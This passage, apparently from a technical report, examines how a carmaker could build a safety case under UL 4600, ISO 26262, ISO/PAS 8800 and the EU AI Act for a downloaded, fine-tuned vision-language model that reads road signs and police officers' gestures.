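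The downloaded VLM most closely resembles a COTS component. Fine-tuning complicates this because the carmaker changes the weights the provider supplied. But it would be hard to argue that this makes the VLM the carmaker's own development, since almost everything the model can do comes from the provider's training. A VLM that only labels training images is a tool, and so is a large teacher model used for distillation.

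UL 4600 covers potential defects in the item's software and in engineering tools, and it does not exempt software or tools that another company wrote. If a supplier will not share its development records, the integrator must still support the same claim with other evidence.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) describes how makers of commercial chips do not disclose the development records that avionics rules call for, and do not design the chips with aircraft in mind. An aircraft supplier therefore cannot rely on evidence about the development process. The supplier still has to assure that the component safely performs as intended where it is used, but does so by a different method. The comparison with a VLM is limited, because a chip's data sheet specifies its behaviour and a test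 can reveal a departure from it, whereas no data sheet specifies what a VLM should answer when it sees an officer with a baton.

One substitute for supplier records is to limit what the component can do, as with the sign reader's four permitted messages. In its letter to NIST, UL likewise advised developers to consider "hard limits" that keep AI from acting harmfully as a system approaches the boundaries of its ODD. Other standards can also help, because UL allows a safety case to take credit for conformity with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and to use different standards for different subsystems. The carmaker could therefore build its argument about the VLM under ISO/PAS 8800 and place it inside a UL 4600 safety case. It would have to work out most of the connections between standards itself, since *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) found that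 UL 4600 maps to ISO 26262 only in some clauses on change management and hardware development.

A record of safe operation is another possible substitute, but it can mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) studies conservative Bayesian inference, a statistical method for assessors who can state only part of what they believed before seeing the data. The method gives the most pessimistic result across all prior beliefs that fit what the assessor did state. That result is guaranteed to be conservative only for the evidence used, so if the operating records omit details such as which types of failure occurred, it can be more optimistic than an analysis of all the evidence. The paper extends the method to handle such gaps conservatively.

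Suppose that the carmaker's test fleet has driven a million kilometres, and its log lists 12 unplanned stops at junctions without giving their causes. The log is little evidence about the VLM if a dirty camera caused all 12, but it is alarming if the VLM misread an officer each time. A provider's own record would be even less useful. It might show that the VLM has answered a billion questions from the public without a reported injury, but hardly any of those questions came from a moving car.

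### The sign reader's safety case

Section 8.4.1 is the easiest of these provisions for the carmaker to satisfy, since it can measure error rates without the provider's help. Suppose it shows the VLM 5,000 recorded encounters in which an officer signals stop. The VLM answers "stop" in 4,950 of them, "no instruction" in 47 and "proceed" in 3. The rate of false "proceed" answers is 0.06%, which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000. But the false negative rate is 1%, because the VLM missed the stop signal in the other 50 encounters. The 47 "no instruction" answers leave the planning software to follow the traffic light, and if the light is green, the car drives past the officer into the junction. UL 4600's requirement for a false negative rate would expose this danger, which a limit on false "proceed" answers alone would miss.

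The carmaker also needs the false positive rate, which would rise if the VLM mistook people hailing taxis for officers. Neither rate shows which wrong answer the VLM gave, so the carmaker would also benefit from a table showing how often the VLM gave each answer for each true signal.

Training data are harder to assess. The carmaker can count the batons, raincoats and winter uniforms in its own fine-tuning images and correct any shortage, but it cannot do this for the pretraining data and has to infer biases from the model's behaviour. For example, to check whether the model confuses batons with concert glow sticks, it can stage night-time encounters with batons and count the errors. This works for biases someone has thought of, and the prompt elements may suggest more.

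If the carmaker treats the VLM as a COTS component, it has no way to show that the downloaded weights contain no dangerous defect. It could make the weaker claim that, whatever defects the weights contain, the car enters a junction against an officer's signal no more than once in a million hours. Evidence for this can come from the carmaker's own tests and from the separate network that detects crossing traffic. The weak point is a defect that the tests never trigger, such as one that makes the VLM ignore anyone wearing a high-visibility vest with a particular company logo.

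Prompt element 6.1.1.3.a, which is highly recommended, concerns adding up the risks of the whole item. Let the carmaker accept five wrongful junction entries per million hours from all causes, of which other causes already account for four. That leaves one for the sign reader. Now suppose that the tests are too few to support 1 in 1,000 and can only show that the VLM gives a false "proceed" in at most 3 in 1,000 encounters. The car meets 10,000 stop signals in a million hours, so the VLM may be wrong 30 times. If the crossing-traffic network prevents nine out of ten of the resulting entries, three remain:

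10,000 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 3.

The total is seven, which is too high. The carmaker could pay for more tests or improve the crossing-traffic network to prevent 29 out of 30 entries, which would bring the sign reader's share back down to one. UL 4600 permits either, because its acceptability requirement applies to the item as a whole. An integrator can therefore make up for evidence that a provider withholds by strengthening another part of the vehicle. This calculation is valid only if the crossing-traffic network does not tend to fail in the same encounters as the VLM.

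### Who checks the safety case

Conformity with UL 4600 requires both a self-assessment by the developer and an independent assessment. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written for the first edition, explains that the independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and whether each claim could be traced to its evidence. Experts in the development team judged the technical content. The second edition expanded the independent assessor's role, which according to Koopman now also includes examining the technical content.

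The assessor may still work for the same company, provided they are independent of the developers, although Koopman told Mobility Engineering that he encourages companies to use an outside body. The developer does not have to reveal any technical information to the public or to a third party. The assessment report records how far the safety case conforms to the standard but does not reproduce the safety case's contents. There is no certificate, and a company that conforms may never announce that it does.

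These rules suit a company that holds all of its own evidence. For the sign reader, an assessor might ask for evidence that pretraining did not leave the VLM with a dangerous misunderstanding of hand signals. The carmaker's engineers have no records that show this, and a colleague from another department has no better access to the provider. An outside assessor might do slightly better, because a provider that refuses to show its training records to a customer could agree to show them to an assessor bound by confidentiality. But the provider is not the company seeking conformity, and the assessor cannot compel it to share them.

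For pretrained models, the change to the assessor's role may be the most important revision since 2020. In an audit of completeness, a carmaker could have done well by recording that the provider supplied no data and giving a weak reason why this did not matter. An assessor who examines technical substance has to decide whether that reason is sound. An obvious worry is that an assessor employed by the carmaker may be lenient, knowing that a refusal could delay the launch.

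Confidentiality also prevents companies from learning from one another. Several carmakers might build on the same open-weight VLM. If the assessor at one of them discovered that it misreads batons, these rules would not require anyone to tell the others.

### Editions since the voting draft

Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) is free to download for personal use, and the vast majority of its content is identical to the first edition of April 2020. UL's list of requirements changed in the second edition, published in March 2022, includes the safety case, hazards and risks, assessment, sensors and object tracking, but not machine learning or COTS components.

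In 2021, Koopman wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that updates were expected every year or two so that the standard could keep up with the industry. The third edition is now more than three years old, and no fourth has appeared. In that time, developers have moved from separate perception networks to models like Alpamayo.

### Driver assistance, cabin assistants and robots

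According to Koopman's FAQ, UL 4600 covers Levels 4 and 5 and the parts of Level 3 driving that do not involve the driver. It does not cover the effectiveness of driver assistance. If the carmaker used its VLM in an ordinary car to warn the driver about an officer ahead, UL 4600 would not apply, even though a driver who came to trust the warnings could be hurt by a wrong one. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 would still cover that car.

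The scope statement does not mention cabin assistants. An assistant that only recommends restaurants would fall outside the safety case because it does not affect how the vehicle drives. In a driverless taxi, an assistant that passed on a passenger's request to pull over immediately would be harder to exclude, because a misheard request could stop the car in a dangerous place.

UL 4600 also covers remote help only in part. A carmaker might have the car call a human operator whenever the VLM's output about an officer is uncertain. The standard covers whether the car responds properly to the operator's commands, but not whether remote driving is safe. It also doesn't cover any credit that a safety argument takes for a person who drives or supervises, so the carmaker would need to support that part of its argument by other means.

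The plan for UL 4600 has included products other than road vehicles from the start. Underwriters Laboratories mentions mining, agriculture, maintenance and light drones, and in one of its examples a vehicle crosses an open field among cows and hay bales. In slides for the mining industry, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) announced work on a companion standard for heavy trucks, UL 4600-2, and another for drones, UL 4601. The third edition of UL 4600 covers trucks instead.

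A hospital delivery robot might use the same VLM to read door signs and staff gestures. It moves without supervision, so its maker could write a UL 4600 safety case. But the first edition was written with light road vehicles as its example, with no specific attempt to provide extensive prompts for other systems. Many of the general prompts would still apply, but the maker would itself have to think of drip stands, lift doors and patients with walking frames, and would lose much of the benefit of a list others have already compiled.

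The standard also excludes the specific function a product performs, such as cleaning a floor or delivering fragile cargo, and leaves this to product-specific standards. The exclusion matters little for a car, where safety depends almost entirely on driving. But a robot that hands medicines to patients can do harm while standing still if it picks up the wrong bottle, and choosing the bottle may be its VLM's job. A fixed factory arm fits the standard even less well, since the third edition's scope refers to vehicles.

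Robot makers have few alternatives written for learned models. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points to a German application rule, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, on the development and trustworthiness of autonomous and cognitive systems. The rule covers autonomous systems under the Machinery Directive, the EU's law on machine safety, so it can apply to robots. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report on functional safety and AI, covers all industries rather than robots in particular.

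The newest candidate is UL 3115, "Outline of Investigation for Safety of AI-Based Products", which DIN Media, a German seller of standards, lists with a date of 27 March 2026. Its title is broad enough to cover a robot with a VLM. But according to UL Standards' *Product Glossary*, an outline of investigation is a certification document owned by UL LLC, the testing company, and does not go through the consensus process that produced UL 4600.

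## What suppliers must agree to and deliver

Under UL 4600, the carmaker is responsible for its VLM whether or not the provider cooperates. ISO 26262 covers the supplier's side in more detail and offers four routes for bringing another company's component into a vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on that series, and its section 6.1 covers applying ISO 26262 to AI systems, according to ISO's contents list. The four routes suit conventional hardware and software, so applying them to the sign reader takes some interpretation.

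### The development interface agreement

A development interface agreement (DIA) divides the safety work on a component between a customer and a supplier. It falls under ISO 26262 Part 8, clause 5. According to ISO, the clause is meant to define how the two companies' work depends on each other, allocate responsibilities and identify the documents they will exchange.

Before there is a contract, the carmaker requests a quotation, the supplier responds with a tender, and the carmaker evaluates whether the supplier can develop parts of comparable complexity and ASIL under ISO 26262. The evidence may include the supplier's quality management system, its record on earlier projects and the results of past safety assessments. The two companies then plan and carry out the development, arrange the safety assessments, and agree who is responsible during production, service and decommissioning. Part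 8 has an example DIA in an annex.

The carmaker has nobody to sign an agreement with for the downloaded VLM. The provider published the weights for anyone to use, received no request for quotation and may not know that the carmaker exists. Even a provider willing to negotiate would struggle to meet the selection criteria, because it has probably never developed anything under ISO 26262. Hiring an engineering company to do the fine-tuning wouldn't solve the problem, because the clause applies at every level of the supply chain and the engineering company would need its own agreement with the provider.

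Clause 5 exempts some off-the-shelf components. The 2011 ISO edition limited this exemption to hardware, but the 2018 edition extends it to software, such as operating systems, communication stacks and software libraries. The software must either pass a qualification under clause 12 or come from a supplier that developed it as a safety element out of context. If the VLM meets neither condition, clause 5 still applies to it. The carmaker can then rely only on a general provision of the standard, which lets a company depart from a requirement if it has a rationale and has it evaluated.

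### The safety element out of context

A safety element out of context (SEooC) is a component that a supplier develops before it knows which vehicle will use it. Microcontrollers are a typical example, since their makers sell the same chip to many customers. According to Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, the supplier assumes hazards and safety goals in place of the information a carmaker would normally provide. It then derives requirements from them and validates the component under the assumed conditions. It must also declare and justify any life-cycle steps it leaves out, such as tests of the whole vehicle.

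The customer receives a safety manual with the assumed safety requirements and the "assumptions of use", conditions the customer has to fulfil. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, the customer then compares the assumed requirements with those of its own vehicle and checks that every assumption of use holds. If they don't match, the component is unsuitable unless the customer adds further safety measures. The customer must also follow the manual's instructions and justify any departure from them. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, likewise makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all the assumptions.

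This resembles Burton's contract, except that the supplier writes both the assumptions and the guarantee before it has a customer. A provider selling its VLM this way might guarantee at most one false "proceed" in 1,000 stop signals, assuming a camera of a stated resolution, an officer within 40 metres and the exact question used in its tests.

The sign reader's VLM came with no such assumptions. The carmaker could write some itself, but they would describe its own use of the model, and it would still have no evidence that anyone had developed the model to meet them. According to ZVEI, the supplier of an SEooC creates the safety case for the assumed requirements. The carmaker needs that safety case most, and can't produce it after the model has been developed.

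ISO allows project-specific modifications to an off-the-shelf SEooC if the component's specification covers them. For a communication stack, the specification can list the permitted settings. Fine-tuning a VLM is harder to cover, because the provider would have to specify which fine-tuning leaves its guarantees intact without knowing what images the carmaker will use.

An SEooC may also contain functions that a particular customer doesn't need. ISO 26262 accepts this if the customer can ensure that those functions stay deactivated. The sign reader's VLM can also describe paintings and translate menus, but it has no separate menu-translation code that an engineer could switch off, because the same weights contribute to many abilities. Restricting the output to four messages stops the car from acting on a translation, but what the model learned from menus can still affect how it reads a roadwork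 sign.

Assumptions can be a weak point even for conventional components. *Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues, 2012), a paper with authors from Audi and the chip maker Infineon, found that the ambiguity of assumed requirements makes it hard to allocate responsibility along the supply chain. Intertek reports that violated assumptions, not technical failures, cause most integration problems with SEooCs, and that a violation invalidates the component's safety argument.

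The SEooC route could work one step further down the chain, with an engineering company that fine-tunes the VLM, tests it thoroughly and sells the finished sign reader to several carmakers. The company would know the task well enough to write useful assumptions. Its safety case would still have to account for weights whose pretraining it had not seen, but it could spread the cost of the extra testing across its customers.

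### Qualifying an existing software component

Qualification is the process for existing software that was not developed for the current vehicle. *Definition of COTS integration for SW and HW* (Lisner, Peikenkamp and colleagues, 2014), a report from a European research project, describes the process in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The main input is a specification of the component's requirements, which design documents and earlier test results can support.

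Engineers first add the qualification to the project's safety plan, where they identify the exact component, the highest ASIL of its requirements and the work they plan to do. They then document its configuration and interfaces, how to integrate it, how it reacts to abnormal conditions, and its known anomalies with any workarounds. Next they test it against its requirements, in normal operation and in failure. A qualification report records the results, and a final check establishes whether they are valid for the intended use.

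The component qualifies if its specification is available, along with evidence that it meets the specification, suits the intended use, and was developed according to an appropriate national or international standard.

The carmaker can do some of this for the VLM. It can identify the exact weights with a checksum, describe the interface, write a specification for the one task it cares about, and test the VLM against that specification to provide evidence of suitability. But the specification would cover only a small part of what the component does, and the carmaker has no evidence that pretraining followed any development standard. It also could not complete the list of known anomalies, because a VLM's mistakes can seldom be traced to a specific location, the way engineers trace user-reported bugs in an operating system to particular lines of code.

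Structural coverage, a common measure of test quality, is also less useful for a VLM. It measures how much of the code the tests have run, and for ASIL D, the strictest grade, engineers must verify that their test cases are complete by this measure. Coverage matters in ordinary software because an untested branch may hide an error. But many neural networks perform almost the same sequence of operations on every image, so a single photograph could produce nearly full coverage of the code that runs the VLM while revealing little about how the model responds to any other photograph.

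Lisner and colleagues note that a qualification is valid only for an unchanged implementation. The carmaker would therefore have to qualify the VLM after fine-tuning it, and repeat the necessary tests whenever it changed the weights again.

The newer ISO/PAS 8926, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), offers some flexibility for software that was never developed under ISO 26262. Engineers rate the component's provenance from P1 to P3 and its complexity from C1 to C3. P1 requires evidence of a development process based on an appropriate standard, P2 allows gaps in that process if engineers judge them acceptable, and P3 covers everything else. C1 means no chosen measure indicates high complexity, C2 means the complexity is high but either poses a sufficiently low risk in this design or is manageable, and C3 covers everything else.

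ISO advises against using a component for functional safety only if it is rated both P3 and C3. Other combinations lead to either the ordinary qualification process or additional safety activities. The VLM's provenance is almost certainly P3, so the outcome depends on its complexity. ISO defines complexity as how difficult software is to understand and verify, so a network with billions of weights would seem to belong in C3. The carmaker might argue for C2 because the system accepts only four messages and a separate network checks for crossing traffic. If an assessor agreed, the VLM could be used, subject to additional safety activities.

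ISO's example measures include the number of lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. Both leave out the weights, which determine almost everything a VLM does, and both could give a low score because the program that runs the model can be fairly short. A carmaker that relied on these measures could arrive at C1 and avoid the warning. But ISO requires a rationale for the choice of measures, and an assessor should reject a rationale that leaves out the weights.

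### Proven in use

The fourth route lets a company use a component's service record in place of some of the development work that ISO 26262 would otherwise require, if the component has operated for long enough without serious incidents. Clause 14 of Part 8 covers this route, and its headings include minimum information on the component, an analysis of any modifications and an analysis of field data. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the component may come from another vehicle or another safety-related industry, or be an off-the-shelf product not intended for cars.

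A fleet that already used the same sign reader would have a better record than the provider's, since the public seldom uses a VLM from a moving car. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts proven-in-use arguments for machine learning in principle, but points out that the software must be identical, down to the binary, to the version with the history. It gives a year or more as an example of the operating period IEC 61508 requires. A carmaker that retrained its sign reader every three months would never accumulate a year's history for any version.

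Rare failures also demand a great deal of driving. For ASIL D, *On the Application of ISO 26262* gives a limit of 1 FIT, or one incident per billion hours. Suppose that the sign reader carried this grade and had caused no incidents in *T* hours. At 95% confidence, statistics then support an incident rate no higher than about 3/*T*. To bring this below one per billion hours, the carmaker needs

*T* ≈ 3 billion hours.

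The fleet of 1,000 cars in the earlier example drives 10,000 hours a day. It would need more than 800 years.

Other industries have used far lower thresholds. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation from the railway standard EN 50129 for its two highest integrity levels. It calls for a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, together with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. The fleet would reach a million hours in 100 days, but it would still have to keep the same sign reader for two years. A million hours without an incident would support only a claim that the rate is at most about three per million hours, three times the limit the carmaker set for wrongful junction entries.

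### Dividing the work on the sign reader

The VLM as it stands cannot be accepted through any of the four routes, but the DIA still helps identify what is missing. The following table covers a hypothetical case in which the carmaker hires an engineering company to fine-tune the model and the provider is willing to take part. It shows work that each company could do, although ISO 26262 does not assign that work by name.

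| Subject | Model provider | Fine-tuning supplier | Vehicle maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | States what inputs the model accepts and where it is known to be weak | Defines the sign-reading task and its assumptions of use | Sets the ODD and the limit of 1 false "proceed" in 1,000 encounters |
| Pretraining data | Describes the sources and searches them for the customer's test images | Supplies the test images in a form that can be searched for | Decides whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable |
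| Fine-tuning data | Advises on methods that preserve existing abilities | Collects and labels images of signs and officers | Provides footage from its own cameras and reviews the coverage |
| Versions | Keeps an identified version of the weights available | Records the base version and every later change | Approves the version that goes into the car |
| Testing | Shares general test results, including failures | Tests the fine-tuned model on recorded encounters | Tests the whole car |
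| Defects found later | Warns its customers | Investigates and retests | Restricts or updates the feature |
| Safety argument | Contributes evidence about pretraining | Argues that the sign reader meets its requirements | Is responsible for the complete argument |

The engineering company and the carmaker could agree on the entries in their columns in an ordinary contract. Most entries in the provider's column take little extra work if the provider already keeps good records. Searching the pretraining data for a customer's test images would take more work, but only the provider can do it.

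Warning customers about defects is harder for an open-weight model, because the provider often can't tell who has downloaded it. A public list of known defects would be a partial substitute, if integrators remembered to check it.

### What licences and usage policies offer

In practice, the provider's terms often settle its side of the arrangement. They mostly protect the provider.

Alibaba has released many of its Qwen VLMs under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence. The licence lets a carmaker modify the weights and sell products that contain them, such as the sign reader, and has no clause against use in vehicles. But Alibaba supplies the model "as is", without warranties, including any that it is fit for a particular purpose, and the licence makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work".

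Meta's terms for Llama 4, another open-weight family, are more restrictive. Its acceptable use policy prohibits uses that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and lists the operation of "transportation technologies" as an example. Using Llama 4 in a sign reader that can send a car into a junction would be hard to reconcile with that prohibition. The policy also doesn't license multimodal models, including those that accept images, to companies whose principal place of business is in the European Union. A German carmaker therefore couldn't base its sign reader on Llama 4, however strong its safety evidence. Customers in the EU may still use products that others have built with the model.

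Hosted models come with similar limits. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, and list "product safety components" among those areas. In a driverless car, no one can review the model's answer before the car enters a junction. A large customer may be able to negotiate other terms, but would have to do so before designing the product around the model.

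These prohibitions are reasonable for the provider, which has not tested the model for driving and can't supervise how customers use it. They also give an assessor a definite basis for judging a carmaker's evidence. If the provider's own policy prohibits use in transport, the carmaker could hardly cite the provider's general test results to show that the model is suitable for it.

A licence that permits use in vehicles is weak evidence that a model is suitable for them. Apache 2.0 dates from 2004, long before anyone released a VLM under it, and the fact that it doesn't mention vehicles doesn't show that anyone has judged a particular model suitable for use in one.

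### The models beneath Alpamayo

Even a cooperative supplier may have built its model on another company's. For example, NVIDIA built the first of its Alpamayo driving models on Cosmos-Reason, its VLM for reasoning about physical scenes. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the first Cosmos-Reason model was a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Alibaba started that model's language component from the weights of Qwen2.5, a text-only model. NVIDIA has based later versions of Cosmos-Reason on newer Qwen models, so the exact ancestor depends on the release.

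A carmaker that distilled a driving network from such a model would therefore have at least four stages of training behind its product, at three companies:

1. Alibaba trains a language model on text.
2. Alibaba combines it with an image encoder and trains the result on images and text.
3. NVIDIA trains this VLM further on physical reasoning and driving.
4. The carmaker trains a smaller network on the large model's outputs.

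ISO 26262 would extend the supplier requirements to every level of this chain. NVIDIA is a plausible partner for a DIA because it already sells chips and software to carmakers. It can describe its own training in detail, but for the first two stages it depends on what Alibaba discloses, just as the carmaker that downloaded a VLM depends on the VLM's provider.

License terms can also change between a base model and a model built on it. NVIDIA released the weights of the first Alpamayo model for non-commercial use only, although the underlying Qwen model permits commercial use. NVIDIA also warned that the model lacks redundant safety mechanisms and has not undergone automotive-grade validation. That warning is more useful to an integrator than a general disclaimer because it identifies work that remains.

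A long supply chain can also hide the fact that two components were built from the same pretrained model. If the car's sign reader and its crossing-traffic network were both derived from the same Qwen model, the carmaker could no longer assume that they fail independently.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, unlike the standards discussed so far, and it comes closest to requiring something like a DIA. Feakins and colleagues ask whether companies that deploy a general model in a high-risk setting will have duties under the Act even though they can't examine the model's internals.

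Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies a component for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. On this wording, even the publisher of an open-weight vision-language model could have to sign an agreement with a company that built a high-risk system from it. It is unclear how the two would negotiate if the company had simply downloaded the model.

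This duty doesn't extend to the carmaker, however. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. Annex I lists these laws in two sections, and Section B includes the general vehicle safety regulation and the regulation on type approval, the process of approving motor vehicles for sale. Article 2(2) exempts products under Section B from nearly all of the Act's high-risk provisions, including Article 25.

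The Act's requirements for high-risk systems can still affect vehicles indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amend the two vehicle regulations so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts certain later rules on AI safety components. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. They don't include Article 25, which is in a different section of the Act, so future vehicle rules could require better data governance from the carmaker without requiring the model provider to help.

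In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements in its Digital Omnibus package. The delay would matter little for type-approved vehicles, since most of these requirements don't apply to them directly.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever product the model ends up in. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required them to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

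The documentation required by Annex XII would fill part of the provider's column in the table. The carmaker would learn what the model is for and what kinds of data went into it. But Annex XII does not require error rates for any particular task, a list of known defects or a warning when someone finds a new one. The documentation falls well short of a safety manual because it describes the model without guaranteeing how it behaves.

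The carmaker may not receive even this much. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duty if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. Public weights don't reveal where the training data came from, although the exemption presumably exists because anyone can inspect an open model. A customer that pays for a closed model could have a stronger right to documentation than one that downloads an open model.

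The exemption doesn't cover the summary of training content, which every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish using a template from the Commission's AI Office. For data collected from the web, providers list the internet domains they used most heavily. The carmaker could learn from this that the provider used a large photo-sharing site, but not how many of the photographs showed police officers with batons.

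Fine-tuning could in principle make the carmaker a provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on images of signs and officers would use a tiny fraction of that.

### The dispute over medical devices

Makers of medical devices face the same problem and have argued more openly about whether model developers should share the burden. *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* (St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues) describes how manufacturers can treat a pretrained model as "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), a category in the medical software standard IEC 62304 that resembles the COTS components in UL 4600. The category predates foundation models, and the paper argues that the SOUP controls don't adequately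 cover these models' risks, such as misinformation in the pretraining data or harmful examples planted there by attackers.

The Consumer Technology Association, an American industry group, wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the agency's recent guidance on AI. It asked the FDA to clarify the obligations of companies that develop foundation models used in medical devices, and urged a risk-based approach. It argued that these companies should not be subject to the Quality System Regulation, the FDA's rules on how manufacturers control design and production.

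There is a good case for this position. A developer of general models can't foresee every device that might contain its product, and only the device manufacturer knows the patients, the clinical setting and the harm a wrong answer could cause. The FDA's regulation had long exempted makers of components, so applying it to model developers would have treated them more strictly than makers of other components. Developers covered by the regulation might also prohibit medical use, as Meta's policy does for transport, and manufacturers would then lose access to the models.

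St John Lynch and colleagues don't propose putting model developers under the quality-system rules either, but they think making the manufacturer responsible is not enough without a standard method for evaluating pretrained models and, where possible, documentation from the developers. They consider ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, inadequate for these risks without further guidance. If a developer doesn't supply documentation, they say, the manufacturer should verify the device on worst-case assumptions. The paper includes a checklist that could become an official technical report.

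Confusion among manufacturers gives some support to the call for guidance, because a manufacturer that doesn't recognise a model as third-party software is unlikely to ask the model's developer for anything. At an industry cybersecurity conference in Boston in October 2025, the researchers gave 44 attendees a short quiz. When asked what a pretrained model was, 34% chose SOUP, 43% an AI component and 14% an integrated software item. The other 9% weren't sure whether their companies used pretrained models. The sample was small and came from a single cybersecurity event, so the results are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

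China's medical regulator issued a standard for this purpose in 2024, YY/T 1833.5, which covers quality requirements and evaluation for pretrained models in AI medical devices. The researchers used it to check their own list of questions. They found no comparable project under way at the international or European standards bodies.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a European medical device maker whose diagnostic system counts as high-risk could use Article 25 to seek a written agreement with the developer of its model. A carmaker has no equivalent right, even if it builds on the same VLM. The difference arises because the medical device regulations are in Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk provisions apply in full.

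## Training data the vehicle maker cannot inspect

Even a provider that fulfils its disclosure duties under the EU AI Act tells the carmaker only what kinds of data went into the model. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires far more detail, because a learned component gets its behaviour from data. Werling and colleagues observe that safety work therefore focuses less on the implementation and more on the data and tools. The clause suits a dataset that a team collects for one purpose, but is much harder to apply to a pretraining corpus from the web, which the carmaker has usually never seen.

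### The dataset life cycle

Hawkins lists the clause's requirements in his worked case for BSI. Developers must define a life cycle for the datasets used to develop the AI system and identify which properties of the data matter for safety. They must analyse how shortcomings in the data could violate a safety requirement, then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those shortcomings and are traceable to the AI safety requirements. The work products are the life cycle, a dataset requirements specification, evidence from the safety analyses and evidence of what each phase produced.

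ISO's contents list shows seven steps: safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's sixteen pages. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties for engineers to consider, including accuracy, completeness, independence and traceability. One method it describes is a hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. For the sign reader, "no" might reveal that no images show officers at night. Engineers repeat the analysis during the requirements, design and implementation steps.

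Hawkins illustrates the requirements with a road-sign detector. The developers have about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign from German roads, but the vehicle will drive in the UK.

| Criterion | Dataset requirement | How the developers dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent what the vehicle's own camera will see | Confirmed that the collecting camera had comparable performance and the same resolution |
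| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Searched for irrelevant German signs and removed them |
| Accuracy | Each bounding box contains the entire sign, even if something partly hides it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples |
| Balance | Each sign has the same number of samples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Samples represent each viable combination of weather, lighting, obscuration and damage | Found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

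The completeness requirement is more demanding than it looks. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

Covering every combination once for each of the 43 classes would require 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Some combinations can't occur, but a team that wanted several images of each of the rest would need many synthetic ones. Hawkins's developers use generative AI to add glare and rain, and check random samples of the results. An image generator is usually a pretrained model too, so even this carefully managed dataset may depend partly on data that the developers can't inspect.

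In the design step, developers decide what data to collect or synthesise and how to divide it. Hawkins's team uses three sets, for development, internal testing and final verification. The internal test set contains 20% of the images in each class. During implementation, developers collect, prepare and label the data.

Verification then checks that the data meet their specification, and validation checks that they suit their intended use. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the specification requires at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A set of 11,000 images fails verification because only 9,500 have labels. But 10,000 labelled pictures of the same empty street would pass verification, so validation has to catch the lack of variety. Data maintenance continues while the vehicle is in service, for example when a police force changes its uniform.

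### Which steps the carmaker can complete

The carmaker can complete all seven steps for its fine-tuning images of signs and officers. For instance, it could require equal numbers of images for each of the VLM's four messages and hire police instructors to train the people who label the gestures.

Providers assemble pretraining data very differently. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes the automated process behind DINOv2, a pretrained vision model from Meta. The process started with "seed" images from curated collections such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks. A neural network converted the seeds and about 1.2 billion web images into lists of numbers, and software selected the web images whose numbers were closest to those of the seeds. The resulting dataset had 142 million images, about 2,700 times as many as Hawkins's, and nobody chose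 them to meet a safety requirement for a car.

The following table shows which steps the carmaker can complete if the provider has not released its pretraining corpus.

| Step | Fine-tuning set | Pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Yes | Partly: engineers can list possible shortcomings but can't look for them in the data |
| Requirements | Yes | Only as criteria for choosing among finished models |
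| Design | Yes | No |
| Implementation | Yes | No |
| Verification | Yes | No |
| Validation | Yes | Only indirectly, by testing the model |
| Maintenance | Yes | No, except by changing to a newer model |

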